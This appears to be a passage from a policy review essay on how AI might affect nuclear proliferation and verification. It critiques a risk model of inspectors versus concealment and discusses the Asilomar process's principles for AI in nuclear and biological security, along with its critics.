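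If AI advances as fast as in the Transformative scenario, they think efforts have to shift to controlling AI itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Controlling AI means export controls, limits on the spread of model weights, and norms for how developers build and use AI. Reducing demand for the bomb means security guarantees and shared fuel services, so that fewer governments feel they need one. They also write that new "hybrid institutions" spanning national security, AI safety and scientific integrity may be necessary. That leaves room for an international AI body, but they do not describe one or propose copying the IAEA.

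### How much weight the numbers bear

Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic and say they are not making predictions. They have put a version of the model online so that sceptics can change the assumptions, and they report that the three scenarios stay in the same order when they vary the main assumptions. They leave out alliances, regional rivalries, domestic politics and the possibility of an AI system that pursues its own goals.

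The order of the scenarios is probably the most robust result, because the others depend heavily on the model's ceilings. The evasion score can reach 120, while detection stops at 59 with the usual upgrades and at 82 with the moonshot. Hiders therefore eventually overtake inspectors in every scenario, and the growth rate only affects when. Allison and Herzog describe the inspectors' lead as permanent in the best case, slow AI with a moonshot, but by their own equation, hiders catch up about four months after the ten-year window closes. The 98 per cent cut in risk holds within the decade but is temporary.

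The starting point of −30 is also optimistic about inspections. There the formula makes detection practically certain, while the IAEA aims for a probability of roughly 90 per cent when material goes missing. Near-certain detection is also hard to reconcile with how much safeguards missed in Iraq. With a less optimistic starting point, the problem would appear sooner.

The seven-month figure describes how quickly AI models were improving at certain tasks. Nobody has measured whether a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme improves at a similar rate, and some signs of a programme, such as large buildings and waste heat, don't shrink as AI improves.

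The advice on opportunism is better supported than the advice on the detection floor. The ten-year risk more than doubles when the assumed boost from opportunism is raised from its lowest to its highest value. But Allison and Herzog also write that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under their equation, the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent, because it is proportional to one minus the floor, which would drop from 0.90 to 0.85.

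The article won a Society for Risk Analysis prize for work with the most significant impact on the theory or practice of the field, according to Herzog's *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (2025). That seems fair, since the article's main achievement is to make people state their assumptions about the race, whether or not the percentages are right.

### Montgomery's objection

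An obvious objection is that people have predicted a rush to build nuclear weapons before. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects new tools to make little net difference. Allison and Herzog answer his essay in their later article.

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, points out that a state that acquires a technology may lack the skills and industry to use it. The state also needs competent management to fit the technology into a large existing programme. Meanwhile, other states respond with export controls, sabotage and closer monitoring.

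The main example is Khan's network, which should have been the ideal case for rapid spread. Khan had stolen plans for enrichment equipment, but they were incomplete and came without the designers' know-how. By one estimate, Pakistan needed six years to finish its version, against an average of two for simpler home-grown programmes. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties. Because the customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence could follow the shipments, and in 2003 they traced one cargo for Libya from the factory. North Korea did better with Khan's designs, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed it up. Montgomery counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation.

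Allison and Herzog reply that those cases involved hardware, whereas AI is cheap and already widespread. Most governments will therefore have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. AI may also help transfer the know-how that Khan's customers lacked.

This answer is good on skills but weaker on management, because excellent advice doesn't fix a badly run programme. It also mostly doesn't address Montgomery's point about feedback. In the Khan case, the spread of the technology created the clues that led to better detection. In the model, detection improves in years 3 and 7 whatever the hiders do, although Allison and Herzog acknowledge that real upgrades follow crises. If each discovered programme triggered the next upgrade, the model would probably produce less bleak results, at least where AI progress is slow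 enough for the reaction to matter.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), two researchers from Herzog's circle, reached a calmer conclusion in *Revolution or Evolution?*, which came out in the same month as the article but was not a response to it. They spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists on how AI might affect weapons of mass destruction over the next five to ten years. They found that the change so far has been evolutionary, and they sum up the effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". AI learns from data, so it helps least with physical work that nobody has digitised. They also stress that greater capability doesn't by itself give a government the intention to use it.

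The two views conflict less than they seem to. The ten or so states counted in the article's rate of attempts already know how to make nuclear fuel from start to finish, so they aren't held back by a lack of access. But a tool that only made them more efficient might still let them work with fewer people and smaller sites, which would make inspection harder.

### AI in the inspectors' hands

AI could help inspectors manage a heavy workload. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept almost 1,400 cameras running, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked over 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Software that picks out the few unusual minutes in months of footage would free inspectors for work that needs judgement. The agency already applies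 machine learning to remote monitoring, and outsiders keep offering more tools. In November 2026 Green Savers' *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* (2026) reported on a system from the University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, that might help inspectors detect uranium enrichment.

AI has had mixed results in nuclear inspection so far. Montgomery thinks it looks at first glance more useful to inspectors than to cheats, but cites a trial in which machine learning searched news articles for signs of proliferation and missed risks that analysts already knew about. Inspectors also have to be able to defend an accusation to governments, few of which will be persuaded just because software flagged something. Cheats, meanwhile, can use AI to produce fake images and documents as cover.

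Software also can't get inspectors into sites that a state has closed to them. In June 2026, Iran had still not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent before the conflict. According to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), a Reuters report, inspectors first wanted to check on their return whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Iran had said days earlier that it had no plans to let them in.

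### A slow agency as a template

Allison and Herzog describe a "dual lag" in verification agencies, which are slow both to regulate new concealment tools and to adopt new detection tools. Promising software can sit unused for years while governments worry about sovereignty, companies protect their secrets and officials work through validation procedures. At a 2025 meeting to prepare the NPT review, member states "once again sidelined" the use of new technology for detection and verification, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*.

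Allison and Herzog make this point only about nuclear inspection. Extending it to an AI agency is an inference, but a fairly short one. The IAEA has had decades to catch up after each failure, while the material it tracks has stayed the same. An AI agency would have to inspect the fast-moving technology itself. In the model, ordinary detection upgrades come four years apart. In that time, something that doubles every 25 months doubles almost twice, and something that doubles every seven months doubles nearly seven times.

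A new agency could avoid part of this by writing Allison and Herzog's advice into its founding agreement, with a technical body that has the power to change inspection methods as models change. It would have no old equipment or habits to defend. But secrecy and sovereignty, which delay new tools at the IAEA, would probably be greater obstacles in AI, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

Their results also give governments a nuclear reason to want some control over AI, since better detection alone fails in the fastest scenario.

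## What Herzog would carry over from nuclear arms control

Herzog and his colleagues at CNS want restraint to begin before a technology is militarised or hard to restrict, an approach Shaw and colleagues call anticipatory arms control. The definition covers when restraint should begin, but not who agrees to it, whether it binds them or how anyone would check compliance.

Anticipatory arms control is different from a treaty or an inspectorate, though it could lead to either. A treaty commits states to written limits, and an inspectorate like the IAEA checks whether they are keeping a promise they have already made. Company self-regulation can come early enough to count as anticipatory, but then the company decides alone. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Herzog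 and colleagues mention that decision and argue for a standing forum in which outside security experts would share in such judgements. They reason that the developer usually notices a new capability first, but that it takes a weapons expert to judge when the capability creates a concrete security risk.

### The Asilomar process

They are trying to create that forum through the Asilomar process, which began the day after Anthropic's announcement with a two-day conference of more than 100 experts at the Asilomar grounds in Pacific Grove, California. According to CNS (2026), the participants came from AI companies, US national laboratories, several foreign ministries and universities, and George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate, supported the event financially.

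The conference programme, CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Swiss foreign ministry among the speakers. Ian Stewart, the CNS colleague who had rejected the IAEA model for AI in 2023, was also on a panel. Herzog was to discuss how AI might affect escalation in a crisis and, in the closing session, present concrete proposals for governing AI in the nuclear field.

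The location was chosen to recall a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, whose dangers nobody yet understood. They had already paused some experiments, and they agreed to resume most of them under precautions that matched the estimated risk. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned that advice into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The scientists' restraint was then backed by an organisation with real leverage, which the new process does not yet have.

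Shaw and colleagues also take inspiration from the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash's members had knowledge but no weapons, and worked by persuading governments. AI companies control much of the technology themselves, so the organisers want them to take part.

In June the conference secretariat published seven principles, set out by Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In shortened form they are:

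1. AI must protect human survival.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate and govern the risks.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
6. AI governance must include the whole world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

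The 2026 principles are separate from the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023). The secretariat adopted the 2026 principles on the basis of the discussions, which is a weaker endorsement than having 100 experts sign them, and describes them as open to refinement.

Some are more specific than their titles suggest. Under the second, governments should introduce new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when those who want them have shown that the systems reduce the risk of nuclear use. This rule doesn't require anyone to count AI models.

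### Developers, monitoring and incentives

The fourth principle is that developers should assess new capabilities before release, recognise how these might lower practical barriers or change incentives, and support stronger oversight as risks grow. Considering incentives goes beyond testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. For example, if a model made submarines much easier to find, a government that relied on missile submarines might fear losing them in a first strike and put its other weapons on higher alert. A company's own testers could easily miss this risk, which is probably the best reason to involve arms control specialists.

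Berke and colleagues add that developers' legal, financial and institutional obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. But they set no threshold, name no capability that should delay a release, and don't say who would decide. A few weeks later, Shaw and colleagues wrote that it was time to develop shared standards and thresholds.

The fifth principle concerns inspectors and analysts who use AI. An accusation that a state has diverted nuclear material can have grave consequences, so Berke and colleagues want the tools to meet established standards. Analysts should be able to explain a result and show where the data came from, and a human must remain accountable for the judgement. The principle also calls for protecting the monitoring models themselves, because a state that obtained a copy could try different ways of disguising a plant until the software no longer detected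 it. Protecting the models is hard to reconcile with explaining their results, since an accused government will want to know how the software reached its result, and a full answer might help a future violator avoid detection.

The sixth principle draws most directly on nuclear policy. Berke and colleagues want governments to pair restrictions on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. In the New Frontiers interview, Herzog likewise divided the tools of nuclear nonproliferation into those that limit supply and those that reduce demand. He also explained that sanctions can backfire because a country that can't buy what it needs may learn to make it at home, making its programme harder to see.

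Herzog was talking about bombs, but Horowitz and Kahn expect something similar from the controls on AI chips. It is less obvious what would reduce demand for AI. An ally's nuclear guarantee can substitute for a bomb, but not for AI in a country's hospitals and businesses. The principle works better for the narrower problem it addresses, since a government that feels secure has less reason to seek an AI system's help with a warhead.

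### Old treaties and their pace

Herzog and his co-authors would keep the existing treaties. Shaw and colleagues call the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) "indispensable", and they want the Asilomar process to strengthen such forums rather than bypass them. The process has no legal force, so binding promises not to acquire nuclear or biological weapons still have to come from treaties.

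Their doubts are about speed, and their main evidence is the 2026 NPT Review Conference, which failed even after negotiators had dropped AI from the draft. Perry World House notes that the chair had tried to reduce the text to the treaty's most basic principles. AI didn't cause the failure, and a conference that cannot agree on the basics is a poor test of whether diplomats could ever agree on AI. But the conferences are held every five years, so the next would normally be in 2031, while in Allison and Herzog's fastest scenario, states hiding a weapons programme overtake the inspectors in little more than a year.

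A different problem with the BWC is that it still lacks an effective way to verify compliance. Shaw and colleagues expect this to matter more as AI becomes part of practical work in synthetic biology, because a deadly capability could emerge before anyone can confidently say that a weapons programme exists.

AI diplomacy has moved faster, with safety summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and a separate series on military AI. Shaw and colleagues think these meetings have been useful but cover so many topics that nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked. They want the Asilomar process to be narrower than the summits and quicker than the treaty reviews.

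Herzog's research offers another reason not to wait for a comprehensive treaty. He wrote a chapter of *Atomic Backfires* on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Discussing the treaty with New Frontiers, he concluded that "sometimes perfect is the enemy of the good." Governments fear accepting a limit that their adversaries escape, he explained, so they insist that the adversaries join too. The negotiators ended up with a list of 44 states that must all join before the treaty can enter into force. Nine have not, and each of them can in effect veto it.

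The treaty has still been useful. Its organisation in Vienna already monitors the world for nuclear explosions, although it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

Herzog does not apply this lesson to AI in the interview. If it carries over, governments should let a smaller group start an AI agreement rather than make it depend on a long list of ratifications. But the test ban's drafters had a good reason for their list, even if it worked out badly. As with the 21-country statement, a smaller group might not include the United States and China.

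### A small start with China

CNS lists a six-month US–China pilot among Herzog's proposals. It would avoid the ratification problem because it would only test AI for guarding civilian nuclear sites. Neither government gains if a terrorist steals plutonium from the other, so securing these sites is one of the few areas where the two rivals want nearly the same thing.

The United States and China have worked together on nuclear security before. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, describes a training centre that the two countries built 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. Presidents Obama and Hu signed the agreement in January 2011, and the centre opened in 2016. NTI has also held talks with the Chinese body that runs the centre, including on the security of advanced reactors and norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The centre took five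 years to open, which suggests that six months would be enough for a trial of existing software, but probably not for anything that required new institutions.

The pilot wouldn't address the most dangerous case. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on a separate US–China dialogue whose members worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Guarding a reactor together might build some of the trust needed to discuss this risk, but nuclear states are especially reluctant to show each other their command networks.

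Herzog's 2026 essay "From Proliferation to Restraint", in *The Nonproliferation Review*, has a wider subject than the pilot, but the "process-based approach" in its subtitle fits his other proposals, in which people begin working together before they agree on an institution.

### Reception

Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for an ongoing Asilomar process, but they don't name any of them. Endorsing the need for more meetings is also much easier than endorsing the seven principles, and a company could do it without changing anything about its next model.

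The clearest outside support comes from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, CNS's partners for the second conference, planned for April 2027. The directors of both spoke at the first meeting, so they were already involved. Independent comment on the process seems scarce. The organisers say the next phase has to reach beyond those already convinced, and that many firms and investors do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

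Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explore similar ideas in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They call nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control but suspect it may be too early for formal limits. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They are also warier of companies, whose pursuit of advantage may lead them to undervalue national interests.

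Perry World House likewise sees the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as a promising area for cooperation, but thinks people often overstate the problem of speed. It argues that nuclear risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which takes years. This is a fair correction for warning and command systems, but it is less reassuring in biology, where someone with a laboratory and a capable model doesn't have to wait for a defence ministry to change its procedures.

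### Would restraint only help China?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes a much more hostile view. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They believe China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would hold American firms to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny its adversaries chips, software, cloud access and talent.

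James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, similarly dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

Dodge and Hochberg don't mention Herzog, CNS or the Asilomar process. They object to agreements between states, and they agree with Shaw and colleagues that AI doesn't suit treaties that count and cap weapons, though the two sides disagree about what to do next. Much of the objection doesn't apply to the Asilomar process, because a forum where developers and weapons experts discuss which capabilities to hold back sets no treaty limit for China to violate.

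Herzog also shares some of their suspicion. He told New Frontiers that states have often sought limits on the weapons in which they were weaker. His example is the arms talks that concluded in 1972, in which the United States kept limits on missiles with multiple warheads out of the agreement because it led in that technology. The Soviet Union then built its own and became very good at it, and the Americans began to worry about falling behind. Herzog took the case from a chapter by the historian James Cameron and didn't extend it to AI. Still, it answers Dodge and Hochberg better than anything in the seven principles, because it suggests that a country may later regret having refused limits while it was ahead.

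Their alternative has problems too. They describe how restricted chips and American models keep reaching Chinese users, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. Denial might therefore gain some time, but they say little about what should happen after that.

Their argument about sharing technology is stronger. Dodge and Hochberg recall Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear knowledge, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. The sixth Asilomar principle is that the benefits of AI should reach all humanity, and Shaw and colleagues warn that a process led by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. Yet the April programme listed no speaker from a Chinese institution, and a Stanford researcher covered China. If the organisers bring in Chinese laboratories, they will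 have to decide what to discuss in front of them, but without those laboratories the forum cannot influence one of the two leading AI powers.

### Would companies keep their word?

Others would find the Asilomar process too weak. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. He isn't writing about Asilomar, but his criticism of voluntary safeguards applies to it too. A company that agrees to hold back a model loses money while its competitors sell theirs, and the forum has no power to inspect a model or delay a release.

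Herzog and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the industry "has often stopped short" of restricting its own commercially valuable models, and they present the standing forum as a way to get beyond improvised restraint. Regular meetings wouldn't stop a company determined to release a model. But they could make it harder for companies to say they hadn't known about a danger, and might let several companies adopt the same limit so that none loses by going first.

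The organisers' stronger answer is that early cooperation can produce sound rules, some of which could become law. But they also doubt that governments can still do much, and events in June 2026 suggest otherwise. Dodge and Hochberg recount that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it treat its newest models as export controlled, and that the company temporarily withdrew them from public release.

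One government could evidently still stop a leading developer with a letter, but Dodge and Hochberg complain that the wording was too vague to show whether the controls covered the models, their use or both. Developers and weapons experts who met regularly could help officials write more precise controls, including the kind of triggers Panjabi wants, though a government would still have to enforce them.
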